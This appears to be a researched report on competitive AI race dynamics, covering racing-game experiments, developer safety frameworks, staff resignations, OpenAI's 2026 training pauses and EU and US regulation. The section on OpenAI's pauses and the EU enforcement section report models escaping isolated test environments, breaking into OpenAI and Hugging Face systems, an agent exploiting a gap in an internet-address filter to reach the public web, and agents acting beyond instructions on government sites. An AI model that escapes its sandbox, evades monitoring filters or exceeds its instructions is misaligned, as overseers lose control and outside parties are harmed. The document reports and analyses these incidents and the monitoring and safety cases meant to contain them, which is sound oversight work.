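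The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one of the two fullest regressions, each additional step of lead was associated with about 26 percent lower odds of choosing Unsafe, which is barely significant (p = 0.048). In the other, which leaves out the player's first-round choice, the association is smaller and not significant (p = 0.11). These results apply only when both players had just played Safe. When a player had just played Unsafe against a rival who played Safe, being ahead was instead associated with slightly more Unsafe play. Simpler regressions that do not separate these situations also show a small positive association between being ahead and playing Unsafe.

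Part of the difficulty is that a player's position depends on the same choices that the researchers want to explain. Both players complete the same number of rounds, so the one ahead is always the one who has played Unsafe more often. A habitual risk-taker will therefore tend to be in front, which can hide a tendency to take risks when behind. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) found that winners played Unsafe more often than losers, by 16 percentage points, but the rules guaranteed some difference. An experiment could avoid the problem by giving randomly chosen players a head start.

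People who played Unsafe in the first round had about 24 percent higher odds of playing it later, although this estimate too is not statistically significant in the fullest regression. Fernández Domingos and Han call this persistence "early behavioural momentum". In their preregistered regression, however, people who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival were less likely to play it again in the next round.

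Pham and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, recalculated the main coefficients from the same data and got almost identical numbers. This confirms the arithmetic but does not show that new volunteers would behave the same way.

### Players who copy their rivals

To interpret these patterns, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model with four strategies. Always Safe and Always Unsafe never change. A Conditionally Safe player starts with Safe and then copies the rival's last move, while a Conditionally Antisocial Safe player starts with Unsafe and then copies. The model is evolutionary, meaning that successful strategies spread through a simulated population. A player using strategy B switches to strategy A with probability

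1 / (1 + exp(−β(f_A − f_B))),

where f_A and f_B are the average earnings of the two strategies and β (beta) measures how strongly earnings influence the switch. Players also occasionally switch at random.

When earnings matter a great deal (β = 2), Always Unsafe dominates under the 10 percent cap, the copier that starts with Unsafe dominates under the 60 percent cap, and Conditionally Safe dominates under the 90 percent cap. Always Safe never dominates, because a rival can win by half a step if it plays Unsafe once and Safe from then on. In a nine-round race, that one Unsafe move carries a risk of only 10 percent, even under the 90 percent cap. Conditionally Safe does well under the 90 percent cap because, against an Unsafe rival, it finishes half a step behind, loses the prize and therefore avoids the setback.

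At this setting the model predicts Unsafe play 99, 98 and 2 percent of the time under the three caps, while the volunteers chose it 64, 56 and 56 percent of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han get a better fit with β = 0.01 and more random switching. A player then adopts a strategy that earns 50 units more than their own with a probability of only 62 percent, so the model comes close to the data when its players hardly respond to earnings. The model shows that copying a rival can be profitable in such a race, but it is weak evidence that the volunteers followed these four strategies. It also has no strategy that responds directly to being ahead or behind.

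### Risk and effort when behind

Economists have run related experiments on patent races, in which players decide how much to invest in research. People who fall behind in these races often give up. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, had 94 people in Montreal play 470 races for a prize worth five Canadian dollars. In each round a player could invest 0, 1 or 2 points, at a rising cost. Players invested about 1.7 points on average when tied, 1.5 when leading and 0.9 when behind. Those who began a race with a lead won about 95 percent of the time.

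Other patent-race experiments have had more mixed results. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) found that leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind. Kassab and Xie also describe a 2018 experiment by Philippe Aghion and colleagues that varied the strength of competition. Stronger competition made neck-and-neck players invest more and laggards invest less.

The difference from the AI race experiment probably arises because the two experiments reward speed differently. In a patent race, a follower who expects to lose saves money by stopping. In the game of Fernández Domingos and Han, the faster choice earns extra immediately, and a player who still loses never suffers the setback, so a follower has little reason to slow down. A real AI developer that has fallen behind faces both incentives, since computing power costs money and shorter testing saves it. It might cut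 its tests, or stop competing at the frontier and sell something else.

Tournament studies measure risk more directly. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied professional weightlifters competing for large rewards. Weightlifters must announce the weight they will attempt before each lift, and those just behind the leaders took greater risks. In an earlier version of the study, *Risk taking and performance in multistage tournaments*, risk-taking increased from first place to sixth, then decreased towards the bottom of the ranking. Competitors may therefore take more risks when they have a realistic chance of catching up than when they are far behind. But *Leading effect risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments* did not find the expected increase in risk-taking among professional teams that were behind.

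In *Risk-taking tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka (2010) let two people choose between a safe and a risky strategy. They showed that the choice depends on the size of the lead and on whether the two players' gambles tend to succeed or fail together. When the gambles are linked in this way, the leader can protect the lead by taking the same gamble as the follower. Two AI companies that skip the same test on similar systems may be in this position, which would give the leader a reason to take the risk too.

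### Companies, states and regulators

Every volunteer in the AI race experiment had a rival, and the prize for winning never changed, so Fernández Domingos and Han cannot say how much of the Unsafe play came from competition. Some of it may have come from the extra 1.4 units per round, which a player would have wanted even without a race.

Volunteers received £2 for taking part and could win only £2 more in the race. The weightlifting results suggest that some people still take risks when narrowly behind in contests that matter to them, but unlike AI companies, neither athletes nor online volunteers have to answer to boards, customers or courts.

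A setback in the experiment hurt only the winner who had taken the risk, whereas in the model of Armstrong and colleagues a careless winner brings disaster on everyone. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, argues that each AI company bears only part of the danger its speed adds. In one version of Gan's model, the contest for leadership accounts for 65 percent of the extra risk from racing when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, and 44 percent when that chance is 25 percent. Most of the rest would come from danger that companies impose on others. The volunteers could not endanger others. If they could have, they might have taken more risks because someone else would bear part of the harm, or fewer because they disliked harming others.

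The volunteers also saw every choice their rival made and the risk the rival had built up. An AI company sees a competitor's products but rarely knows which tests the competitor skipped. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend more transparency, more monitoring and credible commitments to safe development. Transparency alone could make development safer or riskier, because players who copy a visible rival will copy its shortcuts as well as its precautions.

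In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, teams usually represent the United States, China and large technology companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions held between September 2020 and July 2024. Company teams stressed safety to governments but often neglected it in their own research, and government teams usually reacted late. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from completing its AI. In a few games, teams agreed to slow down, but usually at least one team broke the agreement.

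These stories can help people think through what might go wrong, but they are weak evidence of what real governments would do. The designers built the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. Three of the designers also ran the sessions, and the paper relies on their recollections. Only 17 of the 43 games have standard written records. In at least 25 games, most of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems.

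*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) adds regulators and users to the developers, and has large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play all three roles instead of people. Pham and colleagues had seven such models play the two-person race. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for people. In further tests, telling a model that its company's executive was highly risk-tolerant instead of very cautious raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Another, smaller model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly worked out the state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time. Pham and colleagues therefore do not treat language models as substitutes for human players.

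## What AI developers have done under competition

In April 2025, OpenAI gave itself permission to relax its safety requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. The permission is in its Preparedness Framework, the policy OpenAI uses to decide whether a risky model is safe enough to develop or release. The framework is public, so it is firmer evidence than most of what outsiders know about AI companies. The rest of the record is mostly press reports, testimony from employees who resigned, and company statements, which are detailed but hard to check.

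### Permission to follow a rival

OpenAI attached four conditions to the permission. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

This resembles the strategy of the simulated players in Fernández Domingos and Han's model who start with Safe and then copy their rival, except that OpenAI promises to stay more careful than its rival. Two companies that both kept this promise could not keep making each other less careful for long, because each would have to remain the more careful one. But a third company with no policy could still lead both to reduce their caution to just above its own level. The condition about overall risk is also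 loose, because once one dangerous system is available, a company can argue that a second adds little risk. OpenAI would make that judgment itself, and under its *Preparedness Framework* a group of the company's own leaders recommends safeguards.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of a second change, which made a mandatory test voluntary. The test checked whether a model could spread disinformation, and the change to it did not depend on what any rival did.

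The framework has two main danger levels, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model with High capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model with Critical capabilities also needs safeguards during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis, called this a weak commitment and noted that OpenAI had not yet decided how to respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI needed a response by August 2026, when it concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical level in hacking. It confirmed the rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra*.

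OpenAI was therefore still applying the framework in autumn 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) had called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but in August Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023.

Developers' safety policies commonly include a commitment to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before the safeguards are ready, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Time magazine reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the magazine that it made little sense for one company to make such commitments alone while competitors pressed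 ahead.

Kaplan's explanation is close to the strongest kind of evidence for the race argument, which is a manager loosening a precaution and naming competition as the reason. But it concerns a promise about future models and does not show that Anthropic cut short any particular test. In August, Axios reported Anthropic's position that its commitment to scaling AI safely had not changed and that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause.

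### Shorter tests and two resignations

According to The Decoder, OpenAI published its 2025 framework shortly after reports that it had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Shorter reviews are not necessarily worse, because computers can do in hours some work that once took people weeks, and the new framework relied on automated tests, with in-depth reviews as a supplement.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways during limited use by the company's own staff. The tests run before deployment had not caught these failures. OpenAI suspended access and built new tests based on what it had learned. Limited internal use worked as a safeguard in this case, but the original tests would have been too weak even if OpenAI had spent longer on them.

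David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned that autumn after three and a half years at the company. In an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, he argued that AI companies were not being careful enough and that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next without taking enough care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

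Robinson's job gave him a close view of what happens before a launch, so his testimony about haste carries weight. But his explanation is partly about habit. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him describing a company that thrived by trial and error, releasing products, looking for problems and improving its guardrails afterward. He thinks this method guarantees periodic failures, which grow as the systems become more capable. A company with no rivals could also work this way to learn quickly from its users, but rivals would make it harder to stop. OpenAI had also reportedly dismissed three safety researchers over an alleged leak, but the press reported no connection to Robinson's departure.

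When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, after three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026) summarises his argument in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He described colleagues who saw the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

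Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. His statement is stronger evidence about the danger than a resignation letter because he was staying at the company. But neither man described a particular test that Anthropic had shortened or skipped because of a rival. Also, neither the employees who resign in protest nor those who stay are a random sample, and many who stay have a financial stake in their company's success.

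### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI halted parts of its own work at least four times between July and October 2026:

| When | What OpenAI stopped | Why |
|---|---|---|
| July | Staff access to the model for long tasks | Failures that its tests had missed |
| July | Frontier models in research systems where they could run code or reach the internet | The break-in at Hugging Face |
| Two weeks, announced on August 18 | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | The break-in, and signs that Astra might be Critical |
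| September 20 to October 1 | One training run, then all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | An agent had reached the public internet |

According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards switched off when they escaped their isolated environment. Without being told to, the models then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others.

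Reinforcement learning, the work that stopped in August, trains a model by having it try tasks and rewarding good results. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold after the two weeks ended. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring took computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of what was used to run the monitored models. It also reported great cost and delays to its frontier research. OpenAI is the only source for these claims, but the halts are hard to reconcile with a simple prisoner's dilemma, in which a company never slows down alone.

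They also fit poorly with Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which the leader slows down while the follower catches up. The technology critic Dave Karpf thought in September that Anthropic was winning, so the company that stopped may have been behind. The model also leaves out reasons a developer has to stop when its AI models have just attacked another company, including lawsuits, angry customers and the fear of a worse incident. Two weeks may also be too short for a rival to gain much.

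The halts are evidence of weak safeguards as well as of restraint. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run or every use of models with tools. It then tightened its controls, but about a month later an agent in a training run got past them. The agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filter for internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI had assumed in its safety argument that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

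For most of the work, that pause was a little shorter than the usual dates suggest. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) counts 11 days from the incident on September 20 to the restart on October 1. But OpenAI stopped only the affected run at first. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the wider decision to September 25, hours after the company disclosed other incidents, so the wider pause would have lasted about six days. In one of those incidents, agents collected information from the Securities and Exchange Commission's website and posted it elsewhere on the internet, which went beyond their instructions.

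### Safety cases, outside evaluators and delayed releases

OpenAI made its next promise on September 28, before that month's pause was over. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that AI companies would find it hard to match the rigour of those industries. The September incident shows the difficulty, since a single false assumption about a filter invalidated the safety argument.

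OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides the company's precautions into those for research, for use by its own staff and for release to the public. Training now takes place without an internet connection, which removes the route that the September agent used, and a run stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online. Staff can also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that under the August rules, the system had up to 30 minutes to raise an alert, and staff then had 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before pausing the work. Those limits covered the time taken to reach a decision, whereas the 35 seconds is the time taken to carry one out.

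All of this comes from OpenAI's own account, but outsiders may soon be able to check some of it. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access similar to employees'. It can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information from their findings and ask for delays in publication.

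Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Anthropic's comparison of such evaluators with bank regulators. Banks obey their regulators because the government can punish them, whereas METR can't punish AI companies. His objection matters less if the aim is only to find out what the companies do, because an evaluator without legal powers can still report that a company skipped a test.

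Both companies have also held models back. Axios reports that they have slowed some releases and sometimes give a model to selected partners first. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) mentions an OpenAI release delayed over safety concerns. Anthropic sells the model it released in November in two versions. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology and is open to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5.2 is only for organisations that apply for it. Anthropic also withdrew two models in June 2026, but the US government forced it to, so this was not restraint by the company. Delays and restricted versions cost sales, so they are evidence against the claim that competition always overrides caution, but they do not show how much longer the companies would have waited without rivals.

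### Calls to slow down

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to improve AI models more slowly. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that work to prevent the risks needs time to catch up, and that AI had been advancing extremely fast since roughly that summer. He says commercial incentives could cause a "race to the bottom". Anthropic had tried to start a race to the top by getting companies to compete on safety, but he had become convinced that this was not enough.

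Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon backed him, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. Employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies had already asked Washington for help in July, while China was relying on open-weight models and building its own governance body, according to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026).

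These calls are good evidence that people in the industry feel pressure to go faster than they would like, but weaker evidence of what the companies will do. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public. A leading company gains from a rule that slows everyone equally, because its lead lasts longer. This motive explains Altman's support less easily if OpenAI was behind. Other critics fear that government intervention would mainly protect established firms.

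Two months later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the previous best was 169 and that the new score was above the earlier trend. Frontier progress had not yet slowed, but much of the work on the model may have come before Amodei's essay, so the release doesn't prove that he was insincere.

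The proposals have since become more specific. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation in November and lists voluntary steps Anthropic has taken. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the principles cover risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing in general.

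OpenAI has proposed limits on how far future systems may exceed human abilities. At each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises the reasoning: a company that holds back alone can fall behind its rivals, and OpenAI's own pause hurt its competitive position. Common rules would let each company know what its rivals had to do. OpenAI has also published data on how its models' ability to predict text has changed over time, as one possible measure of when a model reaches a limit. It has not specified exactly where the first limit would be or how a developer would pass the check.

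American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and a joint slowdown could look like such an agreement even if its purpose were safety. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver to let companies hold safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. On September 18, less than a week after Amodei's essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

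Companies that separately reach the same decision have not made an agreement, so the subscribers will probably need more than similar statements to prove one. But even a weak lawsuit can lead lawyers to advise against meetings. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable, because companies allowed to coordinate on safety might also coordinate on prices or on keeping newcomers out.

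The law allows a company to slow down alone, as OpenAI did, and a government can impose a limit on everyone. The law mainly blocks private agreements among rivals to slow down. If each company is willing to wait only when the others do, such an agreement would help more than the other two options.

### Chinese developers

Outsiders know much less about how Chinese companies test their models. The Future of Life Institute graded seven developers in summer 2025 on their readiness for extreme risks from future systems. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, reproduce the scores, in which a D is worth 1.0:

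| Developer | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.0 | D |
| Google DeepMind | 0.77 | D− |
| OpenAI | 0.67 | F |
| Meta | 0.33 | F |
| xAI | 0.23 | F |
| Zhipu AI | 0 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0 | F |

The two Chinese companies came last, but three American ones also failed, and the gap between Anthropic and xAI is much wider than the gap between xAI and DeepSeek. The grades cover each company's stated strategy and its research on keeping advanced AI under control. A company that tests its products for ordinary faults could still get a zero if the graders found nothing to credit in those areas. The scores are more than a year old, and the institute is a campaigning organisation.

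Chinese rules from 2023 require a company to undergo a security assessment if it offers the public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion. Chinese officials have been especially concerned with political content, and passing the assessment does not show that anyone has tested whether a model can help with a cyberattack or evade its operators.

Testing before release matters more for open-weight models, which Chinese developers have focused heavily on, because nobody can withdraw them after release. Weak testing in China could also affect American safeguards. OpenAI's clause about rivals applies to any frontier developer, so a high-risk Chinese model released without comparable safeguards could give OpenAI grounds to relax its own. Poor disclosure makes it more likely that an American company would relax its safeguards by mistake, because if it cannot see a rival's tests,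 it may assume there were none.

### Which rival causes the haste

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked them first and second. A week is too short to build a model in response, so at most OpenAI could have moved the launch date or cut the last few days of testing.

The dates don't show whether OpenAI hurried to answer Anthropic or both companies had planned for the middle of November all along. OpenAI may even have launched late because of its pauses. The launches could also have come closer together because both companies expected Chinese developers to catch up within months and shortened their schedules, even if neither was reacting to the other.

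The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, so a week's delay matters little in competition with China, but it can decide which American company has the best model on the market. Domestic competition is therefore the more likely cause when a company cuts the final days of testing. Chinese competition is more likely to affect slower decisions, such as how much to invest or whether to stop for a year.

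People's stated motives fit this division loosely. Robinson complained about the sprint between launches. Coxon's colleagues feared "a competitor", which could be in San Francisco or Hangzhou. Amodei blames commercial incentives for the race to the bottom, but he also cites the danger of leaving AI to authoritarian powers as a reason to build it at all. In September, the same week OpenAI paused its training, Donald Trump rejected new restraints. He told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there, Condon reports.

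The causes of what happened in early 2025 are just as hard to separate. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January, and by April OpenAI had adopted its clause about rivals and the press was reporting shorter safety reviews. This sequence fits the race argument, which predicts weaker safeguards after a Chinese advance, but American companies were also releasing new models in those months, and OpenAI's clause did not name a country.

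### Records that would separate the causes

Public release dates can show whether launches cluster, but a cluster has too many possible causes. To identify the cause, researchers would need several dates for every model: when training ended, when safety testing began and ended, when outside testers got access, and when the company published its safety report. Most importantly, they would need the launch date the company planned when testing began, every later change to it, and the reasons managers gave at the time. They would also need a list of tests the company planned but did not run, to see whether less time also meant weaker safeguards.

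With such records, a simple comparison would be possible. Let T be the number of days a company spends testing a model. Let A be 1 if an American rival launches a comparable model during the testing and 0 otherwise, and let C be the same for a Chinese rival. Then

T = a + bA + cC,

where a is the usual testing time, and b and c are the changes that go with each kind of rival. If b were −10 and c were −1, an American launch would go with ten fewer days of testing and a Chinese launch with one. A serious study would also have to allow for the size and danger of each model, and for better tools that shorten tests without weakening them.

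Companies often have some idea of when a rival will launch and may plan around it, so unexpected launches would be the most informative cases. There are few frontier developers and each releases only a few major models a year, so even good records would give rough answers at first. A steady fear of China that shortened every schedule equally would also not show up in this comparison. Internal memos about budgets and deadlines would be better evidence of that fear.

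Another check is to look at how Anthropic responded to OpenAI's pauses. If Anthropic brought a launch forward or shortened its tests when it learned that OpenAI had paused, its planning records from September should show the change. METR now has people inside both companies and could ask to see those records.

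## How the United States and the European Union regulate AI

METR can see Anthropic's and OpenAI's records only with the companies' permission, but since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand documents from the developers of the most capable models and fine those that refuse. The US federal government has no comparable power, because Congress has never passed a comprehensive law on AI. American rules come from a few states, presidential orders and older laws, such as those on exports. Even so, the federal government forced two frontier models off the market in June 2026, while the Commission had only asked questions by December.

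### European rules for uses of AI

Most of the EU AI Act regulates AI according to what people use it for. *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, lists nine banned practices, including scoring people on their social behaviour, scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases, and using AI to read employees' emotions at work. Eight bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on December 2, 2026. A company that breaks a ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

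The Act allows high-risk systems, which are those whose errors could seriously harm someone's health, safety or rights, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps a surgeon operate. Companies that sell them must manage the risks, use suitable data, keep logs and make sure people can oversee the system. Most of these duties do not apply yet. An amending law postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026).

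The transparency duties in the EU's AI Act have applied since August 2026. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with a chatbot, label deepfakes, and embed marks in AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

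None of these rules depends on how capable a model is. A program that sorts job applications can be high-risk even if it runs on a small, old model. A separate chapter of the Act bears most directly on a race for capability. It covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into many different products.

### General-purpose models and systemic risk

Every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, give certain information to regulators and to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes these as the basic duties. Companies from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

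Further duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The Commission's examples include chemical and biological attacks, hacking, and loss of control over the AI itself. Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and D is the number of tokens in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024 with 405 billion parameters, trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵, nearly four times the threshold.

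Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must:

- evaluate it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on from attackers.

Compute is a crude measure of danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, so a dangerous model could one day fall below the threshold, and some models above it are already harmless by current standards. The Act therefore lets the Commission add a model that falls below the threshold and lets a developer argue that its model is an exception. Compute is still useful as a measure because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of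 learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be months before anyone can test what the model can do.

### The Code of Practice

The Act's duties are broad, so a company may not know how much evaluation is enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's duties. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and Meta is the best-known developer to refuse. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

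That chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A signatory writes a safety framework, much like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and sets the levels of risk it will accept. For each new model, it sends the AI Office a report describing its evaluations and safeguards. It must also normally let independent evaluators test the model. After learning of a serious incident, the company must file a first report within two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

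Companies that do not sign must show that they meet the Act's requirements in some other way. The Commission has promised signatories more trust and told the others to expect more requests for information. Christoph thinks this could persuade more companies to join, provided the AI Office visibly treats the two groups differently.

Under the Code, each company writes its own framework and decides which risks are acceptable. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), several civil society groups object that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check declared compute and evaluation results. The objection is strong, because a regulator that cannot rerun the tests has to trust the company that ran them.

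### What the AI Office can do

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could investigate or fine anyone (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The AI Office now has three main powers. It can demand information under Article 91. If that is not enough, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, with access to the source code if necessary. Under Article 93, it can require a company to reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3 percent would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent.

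The European Commission's AI Office prefers to start with technical dialogues with companies and keeps its formal powers for cases that dialogue does not resolve, according to an answer on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk. It may also lack the staff to do much else. The enforcing unit had 36 people when its powers took effect, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 by 2030.

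The Commission's powers seem to have had some effect before they began. In spring 2026, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic was under pressure to provide access to Claude Mythos. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that a Commission spokesperson said the EU would make sure it got access after August if it needed to.

On August 24, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). OpenAI received requests after the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic after one of its models gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies had already volunteered documents, which the Office found insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under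 human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November, the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, which ones had affected the EU, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers such cases. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and lawyers quoted by Constantin think this exempts the incidents. The Commission could respond by citing Article 55, which requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use. It could also argue that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. That second argument is weaker, because the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and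 attacking Hugging Face was not the model's intended purpose.

If the lawyers are right, the Act is weakest in the months before a model's release, when OpenAI's own record shows the most serious problems. A company could then be fined for poor security around a model it sells, but not for letting an unreleased model escape.

### American state laws

California and New York have the main American laws on frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. They must follow that framework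 and publish a report on their risk assessments when they release a new model. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

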